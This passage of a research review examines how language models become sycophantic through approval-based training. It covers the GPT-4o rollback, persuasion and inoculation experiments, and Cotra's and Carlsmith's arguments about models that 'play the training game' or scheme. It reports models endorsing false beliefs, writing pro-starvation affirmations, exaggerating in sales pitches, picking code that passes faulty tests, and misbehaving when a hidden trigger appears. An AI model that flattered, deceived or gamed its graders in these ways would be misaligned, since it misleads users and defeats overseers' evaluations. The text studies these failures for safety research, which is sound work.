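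Yao and colleagues report that Genadi and colleagues (2026) found base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoning their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, whereas the larger base models mostly held firm on the same test. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training, which fits the results for OLMo-2 better than those for Tülu-3. Base models are not trained to hold conversations, and studies differ in how they make them do so. Yao and colleagues read a single letter from each answer, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length before replying.

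Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, followed preference training more closely, using a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech. When a friend asks about an awful cake, a speaker may want to be informative, to make the friend feel good, and to come across in a certain way. The formula gives each option a total value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made

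A speaker is more likely to choose a remark the more valuable it is. Murthy and Qian estimated the weights for language models from the remarks the models chose. They then trained two models on two preference datasets with two training methods, checking the weights at regular intervals. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or method.

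The dataset still mattered, as models trained on UltraFeedback, whose feedback is synthetic, put more weight on information than models trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset of human choices described earlier. However, both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the lasting influence of the starting model could include earlier training on approval and doesn't measure what pretraining alone contributes. The weights also summarise behaviour, so a high weight on kindness is consistent with a habit as well as a goal. Murthy and Qian found that prompting for an assistant that wants to make someone feel good produced a sycophantic pattern of weights without further training.

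### Two cases of training on approval

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer linking sycophancy in a released model to its own use of approval in training. OpenAI released it on 25 April and withdrew it within days. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

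The second account gives more detail about training. The update combined the reward for users' clicks with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary on the account, adds that memory could also increase sycophancy, though not consistently.

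Changing the relative weight of two rewards can reverse the direction of training even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, while the signal from users' clicks scores it 0.5 higher. If the clicks have 20% of the total weight, agreement scores 0.14 lower than correction overall. If they have half, it scores 0.10 higher, and optimisation starts to increase agreement. By OpenAI's explanation, the problem was whose approval counted and how much, since its primary reward had been working against sycophancy.

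The changes in GPT-4o went beyond agreeing with claims. lennxa's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reproduces the opening of the second account, which says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

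The episode did not test whether this range of behaviour came from transfer, because people use ChatGPT for all kinds of conversation and could give feedback on any answer. They may have directly rewarded validation of their doubts as well as praise for their work. To show transfer, OpenAI would have needed to exclude some subjects or behaviours from the feedback and then look for changes in them. The company also changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the feedback contributed.

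El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a more controlled experiment in which models competed to win over an audience. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and the audience voted. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate its winning messages. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

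GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful features, and El and Zou had people validate its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of messages with each feature before training, after training on winning messages, and after training on winning messages and audience comments.

| Feature | Qwen: before | Qwen: winners | Qwen: winners and comments | Llama: before | Llama: winners | Llama: winners and comments |
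|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harm on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The harmful feature became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The headline 188.6% increase in social media disinformation was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell. El and Zou also pair some headline figures from different runs. They report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama trained on winners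 alone, and the rise in deception came from Llama trained on comments as well.

The link between winning approval and misleading people is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After training, Qwen's sales pitches won at most about half a percentage point more often, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, or from about 9 misleading pitches to 15 across the 1,024 products tested. Llama's sales pitches did gain approval. When El and Zou showed people pitches from before and after training on winners and comments, people preferred the later version 56.2% of the time.

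This experiment tested one narrow form of transfer. The products, candidates and articles in the test were not in the training data, so if the ideal formula fully described the effect of training, the models would have behaved on them exactly as before. Their behaviour changed, and the change must have come through shared parameters. But the main experiments tested each model only on its own task, and the new products were all electronics, like those in training, so they don't show whether a model trained to sell headphones would also flatter voters or tell a user that a weak essay was good.

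The audience also rewarded habits such as exaggeration and invented detail rather than agreement, because a shopper reading a pitch has usually stated no opinion for the model to echo. If training on sales left a general tendency to seek approval, the model should pick up different habits with a different audience, whereas a model that had only learned to exaggerate would keep doing so even with people who dislike it.

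### Subtracting the agreement bonus

If the agreement bonus drives sycophancy up, taking it out of the reward should stop the rise. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to take out. They require that training leave the model no more likely to endorse a user's false belief than it was before. Among all the sets of answer probabilities that satisfy this condition, they look for the one closest to the ordinary ideal solution, measuring closeness by the same kind of penalty that limits drift during training. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that developers could reach it by changing the reward:

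corrected reward = r(answer) − λ, if the answer endorses the false belief

All other answers keep their original reward. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with equal scores, λ comes to exactly 0.41, the size of the agreement bonus, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with rare excellent corrections, λ is about 0.83 at β = 1, but no penalty is necessary at β = 3.

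The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any that came from pretraining or imitation would remain. A model that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time before this step would still do so afterwards. Because calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one value for all prompts. This version prevents an increase on average but may penalise some prompts too much and others too little. Both versions need a way to recognise when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. This is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief subtly, for example by selecting facts that support it, and a model under training may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways that an imperfect detector misses.

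Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty but cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. This does not prove that the reward had caused the sycophancy, because a large enough penalty on agreement will reduce agreement even if it came from pretraining. Shapira and colleagues themselves describe such penalties as directly penalising "the metric one wishes to decrease".

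Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also reduced sycophancy, using a very different reward that relied on neither human preferences nor correct answers. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times and predicts, each time, how often its other attempts will give each answer. An answer earns a higher reward if it turns out to be more common than the attempts predicted, and a separate part of the reward favours accurate predictions. The share of answers that flipped when the user applied pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers got comparable results from two existing methods that train on correct answers. Since quite different treatments reduce the behaviour, the success of any one of them is weak evidence about where sycophancy comes from.

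Failure would also be hard to interpret. If sycophancy still rose under the penalty, the agreement bonus might not be the cause, the detector might have missed subtle endorsements, or λ might have been too small. The reward model could also be the wrong place to intervene. When Fein and colleagues deleted what looked like the agreement signal inside reward models, they also removed useful information about which answers were right.

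The smallest sufficient penalty, λ, would be more useful for finding the cause than a large one, because it cancels the reward's push towards agreement without pushing the model towards disagreement. Researchers could train two copies of the same starting model, one with the ordinary reward and one with λ subtracted from it, then compare them on subjects that neither saw in training. If the copy with the ordinary reward agreed more often, the agreement bonus would be the likely cause, and the tendency would have spread through shared parameters.

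## Whether the habit carries over to other topics and other behaviours

The ideal solution to the training problem leaves the model's answers to untrained prompts unchanged, so a habit can spread to new subjects only through the parameters that all subjects share. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far sycophancy spreads in practice. They trained five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate sycophantic answers, using legal questions in some runs and medical questions in others. They then tested the models on finance, security and sports, which the training data did not cover.

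In one training example, a user named Jason believes a company should respond to a competitor's cease-and-desist letter by sending all its confidential information. The answer tells him that he is absolutely right and can do this without consulting a lawyer.

### From one topic to another

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so some runs barely changed the model and others changed it a great deal. For each run, they compared the share of sycophantic answers in the trained subject with the share in a new subject. Another AI model judged the answers, using 256 questions per subject. The two shares followed roughly a straight line once both were on the right scale:

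Φ⁻¹(share in new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(share in trained subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. The slope β is the change in the new subject for each unit of change in the trained one, and α is the intercept.

For models trained on legal advice, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in every new subject. Its slope was about 1 and its intercept about 0, so a model that gave sycophantic answers to 80% of legal questions would give them to about 80% of questions on finance or sports. If the slope were 0.5 instead, 80% in the trained subject would become about 66% elsewhere, and lowering the intercept to −0.5 as well would reduce that to 47%.

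Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth model's behaviour, repeating this for each model and pair of subjects. For sycophancy, the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

This is much stronger evidence than the rough check in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where sycophancy on new subjects rose sharply in one model and barely rose in another. Those results may still fit the line, because a model that learned little sycophancy on the trained subjects should also show little on new ones.

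In the toy model of the previous section, a result near y = x would mean that almost all of the change went into the shared term a rather than the terms specific to each prompt. Other bad habits spread less completely. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained the same five models to give dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with stairs and skip the protective gear. They then tested the models on subjects such as cooking and home repairs.

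How much dangerous advice transferred to other subjects depended on which layers of the network the training changed. Layers are the successive stages of computation between the prompt and the answer. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The researchers also paired runs that had learned the trained habit about equally well. In pairs where the models gave dangerous advice at least half the time in the trained subject, changing the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of 28 percentage points.

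The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, and both lines stayed near y = x. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that sycophancy generalises more easily than dangerous advice.

The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. All of the sycophancy data came from the same source, and in the published examples the user introduces himself and then states a false belief. A model can endorse that belief without knowing anything about the subject, but to give dangerous advice about home repairs, it has to come up with something dangerous itself. If the test questions on finance and sports had the same form as the training examples, they kept the cue for sycophancy and changed only the topic. The result would then show that the habit does not depend on the topic, but it would be little evidence of how the model treats users who state no belief.

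The percentages also depend on the judge. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied stricter criteria to about 547,000 answers from the medical and home-repair tests, the share rated unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, but the relation between subjects remained roughly linear. They ran this check only on dangerous advice, so the sycophancy figures come from one judge and one set of criteria.

### From agreement to other misbehaviour

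A 2024 experiment tested transfer between less similar tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers built eight sets of problems, each scored by a simple rule that gave a worse answer the higher score. In one set, a user describes her views and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim, and the rule rewards whichever answer matches her views.

The researchers collected the model's own answers to these opinion questions and fine-tuned one copy on 500 that agreed with the user. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 500 answers not selected for agreement. The first copy's training resembles approval-based training more closely than training on another model's sycophantic answers would, because a rater who always preferred agreement would have selected the same 500 agreeing answers. But no rater took part, and the selection happened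 only once.

| Problem set | What earns the higher score | Did the copy trained on agreement choose it more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions (used in training) | Matching the user's views | Yes |
| Facts | Endorsing the user's false belief | Yes |
| Unseen events | Confirming the belief of someone who missed what happened | Yes |
| Displayed scores | Picking the answer that the prompt says will earn most points | Yes |
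| Approval | Acting unethically to win someone's approval | Yes |
| Reward | Acting unethically to earn a reward | Yes |
| Code selection | Choosing a bad program that passes a faulty test | No |
| Email assistant | Telling the owner to ignore an email that accuses the assistant | No |

The approval problems come closest to testing whether a model seeks approval in general. In one, a clothing company wants advertisements for jeans that don't flatter most people. The model can use photographs of ordinary customers or retouched pictures of idealised bodies, and the retouched pictures would win the company's approval. After training only on agreement with people's opinions, the model more often chose the unethical option that pleased people.

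This could still be a habit. The company has said what it wants, just as the user in the opinion questions has said what she thinks, so a model could choose the retouched pictures because it has learned to go along with whatever preference appears in the prompt. The model can also see from the displayed scores which answer somebody prefers. In the two sets where the training had no such effect, the prompt contains no opinion to echo, and the researchers thought these sets differed most from the training questions.

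The researchers also tested versions of the problems in which the good answer earned the higher score. On these versions, the copy trained on agreement scored lower on average than both the control and the original model. A model that had learned to seek high scores should have done well here too, unless the training had also made it worse at working out which answer would score highest.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the opinion, fact, unseen-event and displayed-score problems together. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every problem and was then trained on the highest-scoring one. On the other four sets of problems, it chose the bad but high-scoring option 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for code selection.

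Code selection rose most after the mixed training, although training on agreement alone had not increased it. The mixture may have taught the model something that agreement alone does not, perhaps through the problems with displayed scores. This model could also write out its reasoning before answering, and after training that reasoning referred more often to the other person's beliefs and to how the answer would be evaluated, so the model may have been tracking its grader. However, every training problem in this experiment rewarded the wrong answer, which is far from typical of real training.

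Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a more ordinary cause of sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on examples in which a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and work through the solution. In tests after this training, it was also more likely to confirm wrong answers.

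The training data contained no false agreement, so the model had extended a correct behaviour to cases where that behaviour was wrong. The same might happen in approval-based training with unbiased ratings, as discussed in the previous section. Wichers and colleagues show that imitation can have this effect, at least in one small model on one kind of problem.

Changing a model's manner may also be enough to make it sycophantic. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

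### Several behaviours under one name

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy is a single trait. If it were, training that strengthened any part of it should strengthen the rest. They looked inside models for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In their simplest examples, a user makes a claim such as 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. They used only questions the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

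For each behaviour, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity by subtracting one average from another, as Fein and colleagues did for reward models. They then measured the cosine between directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, so the model handled the two kinds of agreement differently even though its words could be identical. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

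Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activity as it answered, a method called steering. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by about 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the other behaviours by only about 1 point. The separation was less clean for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8. The separation was also weaker on harder questions about popular misconceptions.

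Researchers also use the term sycophancy for behaviours other than these three. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image people want others to accept. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts their tests and scores four forms of it. Three are validating the user's feelings, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing of a problem. Testing for the fourth, moral sycophancy, requires two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, to check whether the model's moral judgment changes with the person asking.

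Cheng and colleagues tested eight models and found emotional validation in 76% of answers to requests for advice, far more often than in answers from people. They also found that the preference data used to train models implicitly reward socially sycophantic behaviour. A released model that agrees, praises and validates too much may therefore have learned each behaviour from ratings that rewarded it directly, so finding these behaviours together does not show that one caused another.

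Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two ways that models give in when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion as its own. They found that some models represent the two more separately than others.

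The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine −0.11). The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise one kind from the model's internal activity and tested them on the other. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic answer above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so 0.50 is chance.

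| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Llama, a single direction for both kinds of sycophancy could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many answers stopped fitting either category. Using the two directions separately reduced it to 7%. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and several other features, but warn that their examples may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

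Training may change two behaviours together even when a researcher can change them separately in a finished model. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones were separable in Vennemeyer and colleagues' models, but training Gemma 2B on true agreement alone increased false agreement. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it is a reason not to treat separable directions as a barrier to transfer. Separability still makes it risky to assume that a result about one kind of sycophancy holds for another, and Sharma and colleagues' mixed results from optimising against a reward model are another reason for caution.

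### Shared directions as a cause of transfer

The same tools suggest how transfer might happen. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call a direction that corresponds to a character trait a "persona vector". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure starts with only a plain-language description of the trait. The researchers obtain answers with and without the trait and calculate the direction from them in the same way.

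Chen and colleagues focused on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Their summary, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), reports that adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activity made its answers sycophantic, so the vector affects behaviour as well as accompanying it. Developers can also watch for movement along the vector. *Persona vectors* presents the method as a way to monitor and control such traits, since a model's personality can change unexpectedly.

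If training on sycophantic legal answers moves the model's activity along such a vector whatever the prompt, the model would also become more sycophantic about sports, because the vector represents sycophancy on any topic. This would explain a line near y = x. The effect on a different behaviour would depend on the angle between the two behaviours' directions. In Gemma-3-12B, moving one unit along the factual direction also moves activity 0.84 units along the opinion direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moves activity 0.11 units backwards along the opinion direction, so training on factual sycophancy should hardly affect sycophancy about opinions. Baez and colleagues did not train the models on one kind of sycophancy and test them on the other, so this prediction remains untested.

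The angle between the directions can't be the whole explanation, because later layers process the activity further. In Llama, the directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were almost at right angles, but steering along one still changed the rate of the other, by 11 percentage points for factual sycophancy and 19 for opinion sycophancy.

Finding a sycophancy vector also doesn't prove that sycophancy is one trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that if the vector is the average difference over a set of examples that mixes agreement with praise, it will overlap with the directions for both. Steering along it will then increase both, although a more careful experiment could have changed them separately.

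Results on dangerous advice are another reason for caution. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B towards dangerous advice worked best in the middle layers. But when they trained different parts of the network, transfer declined fairly steadily from the early layers to the late ones. So the layers where steering worked best were not the ones where training made the behaviour spread most. They did not repeat the steering experiment for sycophancy.

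### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If a habit spreads because training changes what the model does in general, giving the model a reason for the behaviour in the training prompt might make it spread less. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, train as usual, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

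Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction in the training prompts, the model carried both habits over to unrelated prompts. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated prompts in English but still often used capitals.

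They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. As a simplified example, suppose a model choosing between a sycophantic answer and a frank one would give the sycophantic answer 20% of the time. Training it to imitate that answer pushes up the answer's log-odds in proportion to the remaining 80%. If an instruction to be sycophantic has already raised the probability to 95%, only 5% remains, and the push is 16 times weaker.

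The effect depends on what the instruction says. Tan and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a result, began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

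Wichers and colleagues, who developed the same technique independently, tried it on their greatest-common-divisor problems. Most instructions that told Gemma 2B to treat the user's answer as correct reduced false agreement on these problems and on other tasks. But small changes in wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

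They also tried instructions to praise the user. Most of these reduced praise but left false agreement unchanged or increased it. Every training answer had contained both agreement and praise, so this result supports Vennemeyer and colleagues' claim that the two are separable, using training instead of steering.

Chen and colleagues developed a related method that uses persona vectors. Wichers and colleagues describe it as steering the model towards the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not internalise that behaviour. In both methods, developers add something that produces the behaviour during training and remove it afterwards.

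Inoculation prompting has several practical limits. Developers must know which behaviour to ask for. In Wichers and colleagues' preliminary experiments on other tasks, the method became less effective as training continued. Two of their six models also became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. An instruction that fails to bring out the behaviour before training is unlikely to prevent it from spreading. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour in experiments on emergent misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers got a stronger response by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

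More seriously, the behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction. Harmless instructions of a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning could also trigger the misbehaviour. The effect was smaller when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or when the training data included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

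Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed bad training examples with good ones. GPT-4o models trained on up to 90% insecure code, with the rest ordinary helpful conversation, misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of their answers on standard tests. But a model trained on 20% insecure code misbehaved in 22.3% of its answers when a system prompt asked it to format them as a Python string.

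None of their datasets concerned sycophancy, but the finding affects how to test for it. A model might answer neutral questions frankly and still flatter a user whose message resembles the conversations in its training data. A test of transfer would need to vary this resemblance as well as the topic. Mukherjee and colleagues' results for sycophancy may be high because their questions resembled the training data, and a test without that resemblance could miss the sycophancy altogether.

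### From imitation to approval

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate answers, usually ones that researchers had selected or generated. Even the 2024 experiment with repeated rounds of selection used fixed scoring rules instead of human raters. The experiments show that sycophancy can spread once a model has learned it, but they don't show that training on raters' approval would teach sycophancy that spreads as easily.

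There is reason to expect training with a reward model to have different effects from imitation of sycophantic answers. Mukherjee and colleagues' training data contained only sycophantic answers. Reward models give mixed signals, and those that Shapira and colleagues measured usually scored corrections of a false belief above endorsements of it. A model trained on such signals might learn to agree only in some kinds of conversation. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with mixed data show that models can learn to vary their behaviour with cues in this way, although these experiments also used imitation, as Mukherjee and colleagues' did.

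Reinforcement learning also trains the model on answers it writes itself, and training on such answers reduced the hidden misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. But approval-based training covers far more subjects than law or medicine. If the same preference for agreement appears in many of them, the shared part of the habit could grow stronger, as it does in the toy model when training includes more prompts.

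The line y = x that Mukherjee and colleagues found might still apply to sycophancy learned from approval. In the previous section's first example, optimisation raised agreement to about 77% on a training prompt. If the line held, agreement would also be about 77% on subjects that no rater had seen. Testing this would require training on raters' choices in some subjects and keeping other subjects out of both the ratings and the reinforcement learning prompts.

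## Arguments over whether training produces a goal of being approved of

A habit of agreeing can spread to every subject without the model aiming at anyone's approval. Some researchers expect capable models to go further, by working out what their graders will approve of and aiming for that. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, described three kinds of model that would all do well in training. A saint has the goals its developers intended. A sycophant wants people to say it has done a good job, and a schemer pleases people because that serves some other goal. (Her "sycophant" has a particular motive, whereas sycophancy is a behaviour that could have several causes.)

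Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argues that ordinary training would probably not produce a model that sincerely wants to do what its designers want. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the possible motives in more detail. Both are mainly about AI systems seizing power, but part of their reasoning also applies to whether training makes models seek approval.

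### The case for expecting such a goal

Cotra imagines a model that can do scientific research by itself. Its developer trains it with human feedback on many kinds of task and takes only basic safety measures. The part of the argument that concerns approval has five premises:

1. Raters make systematic mistakes, so on some prompts they score a misleading answer above an honest one.
2. The model understands its own training, including what its raters believe and what they overlook.
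3. By working out what raters will approve of, the model can outscore an honest model on those prompts and match it on the rest.
4. The same strategy works in every task that people judge, whatever the subject.
5. Training favours strategies that score higher.

If all five conditions hold, training tends to produce a model that seeks approval, even in tasks whose only similarity is that someone judges the result. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

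Her example of a systematic mistake is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would score better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. She also expects subtler cases, such as a model that makes a supply chain more efficient day to day, which its overseers notice, but less resilient to rare shortages, which they don't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes another source of error. Reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. A rater who wants applicants to write better essays, and wrongly believes that praise is how to get them, will reward praise for its own sake.

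For the second premise, Cotra compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading. When she wrote, GPT-3 could not consistently predict text describing its own design, but she expected far more capable models to understand their situation well. They would read about machine learning, constantly deal with evaluators and help build other models, and developers would teach them that they were AI assistants.

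Better raters would make fewer mistakes, but Cotra doubts that they would change the outcome, because training would then reward the model for learning their weaknesses. Honesty can at best get as much approval as approval-seeking does, and only if training contains no prompt where the model can see that misleading people would get more.

In the fifth premise, Cotra's claim that training gives the model an incentive to play the game means that doing so would earn more reward. She also believes that training would find this strategy, but that is a separate claim. Even if training did find it, the strategy would not reveal the model's motive. Carlsmith compares two employees who both work to get good performance reviews. One values good reviews for their own sake, while the other wants a raise to buy a nicer house. Cotra likewise accepts that her model might want something very different from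 reward and play the game only as a way to get that other thing.

### What a small advantage is worth

Suppose that the honest answer and the approved answer differ on 5% of prompts. On those prompts, suppose the approved answer scores 0.41 higher, the agreement bonus used in earlier examples. The two answers are the same on the other 95%, so the advantage of aiming at approval is

average gain = 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02 per prompt

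A difference of 0.02 is tiny. A rater comparing two answers whose scores differed by that much would choose the better one about 50.5% of the time. If training selected between whole strategies by their average scores, with β at 5 as before, it would raise the odds of the approval strategy by only about 11%.

However, training acts on individual answers. On prompts where honesty and approval conflict, it multiplies the odds of the approved answer by about 7.8, so the rarity of these prompts offers less protection than the average suggests.

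The approval strategy would still score lower overall than honesty if thinking about the rater made answers worse by more than 0.02 on every prompt. Carlsmith also discusses "slack", meaning how far training lets a model fall short of the best possible performance. With a lot of slack, an advantage of 0.02 might make no difference.

Cotra thinks it is "dangerous and brittle" to rely on honesty being simpler or more natural for a network to learn. She argues that training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably gets more reward than honesty does.

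Her reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that honesty loses, but honesty need not lose to a deliberate pursuit of approval. A few simple habits, such as agreeing when the user sounds sure, could get most of the same bonus. If they got nine-tenths of it, deliberately working out what raters want would add only about 0.002 per prompt. That gain would be larger if raters' tastes varied a lot, for example if they liked praise for poems, disliked it for code, and wanted bluntness whenever a user asked for it. Each exception would require another habit, whereas a model that worked out the rater's wishes could handle them all in the same way.

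### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

The game-playing agent mentioned earlier is the clearest demonstration that good performance can be consistent with more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained it on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

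The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. If the baseline above is a fair guide, an agent that ignores the coin runs into it by accident about half the time, so ignoring it would have lost the agent only about 1% of its total reward. This partly supports Cotra's view that a few revealing situations are enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last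 fifth of the level taught the agent to seek them anywhere.

A small amount of variation is not always enough, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the mouse still tended to head for the corner, and this changed only when the region was quite large. Heading for the corner presumably still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so it lost little by this mistake, whereas an agent that missed a displaced coin lost all 10 points. An honest answer that loses 0.41 may be more like the mouse's small mistake.

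Prompts on which raters make mistakes work like levels with a displaced coin. On these prompts, the honest answer differs from the approved one, and training rewards the approved one. But a model could give the approved answer either because it has a goal of approval or because it has a collection of habits that happen to please raters, and these prompts don't distinguish the two. Cotra's argument also needs training prompts where the usual habits fail and only a model that considers its grader does well.

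In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing. Similarly, a model might keep agreeing with people after agreement stopped winning their approval.

### Whether a model has to want its reward

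Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the step from earning reward to wanting it. He was responding to people who seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. A simplified version of the rule that updates the model shows why it doesn't:

change in parameters ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log p(answer)

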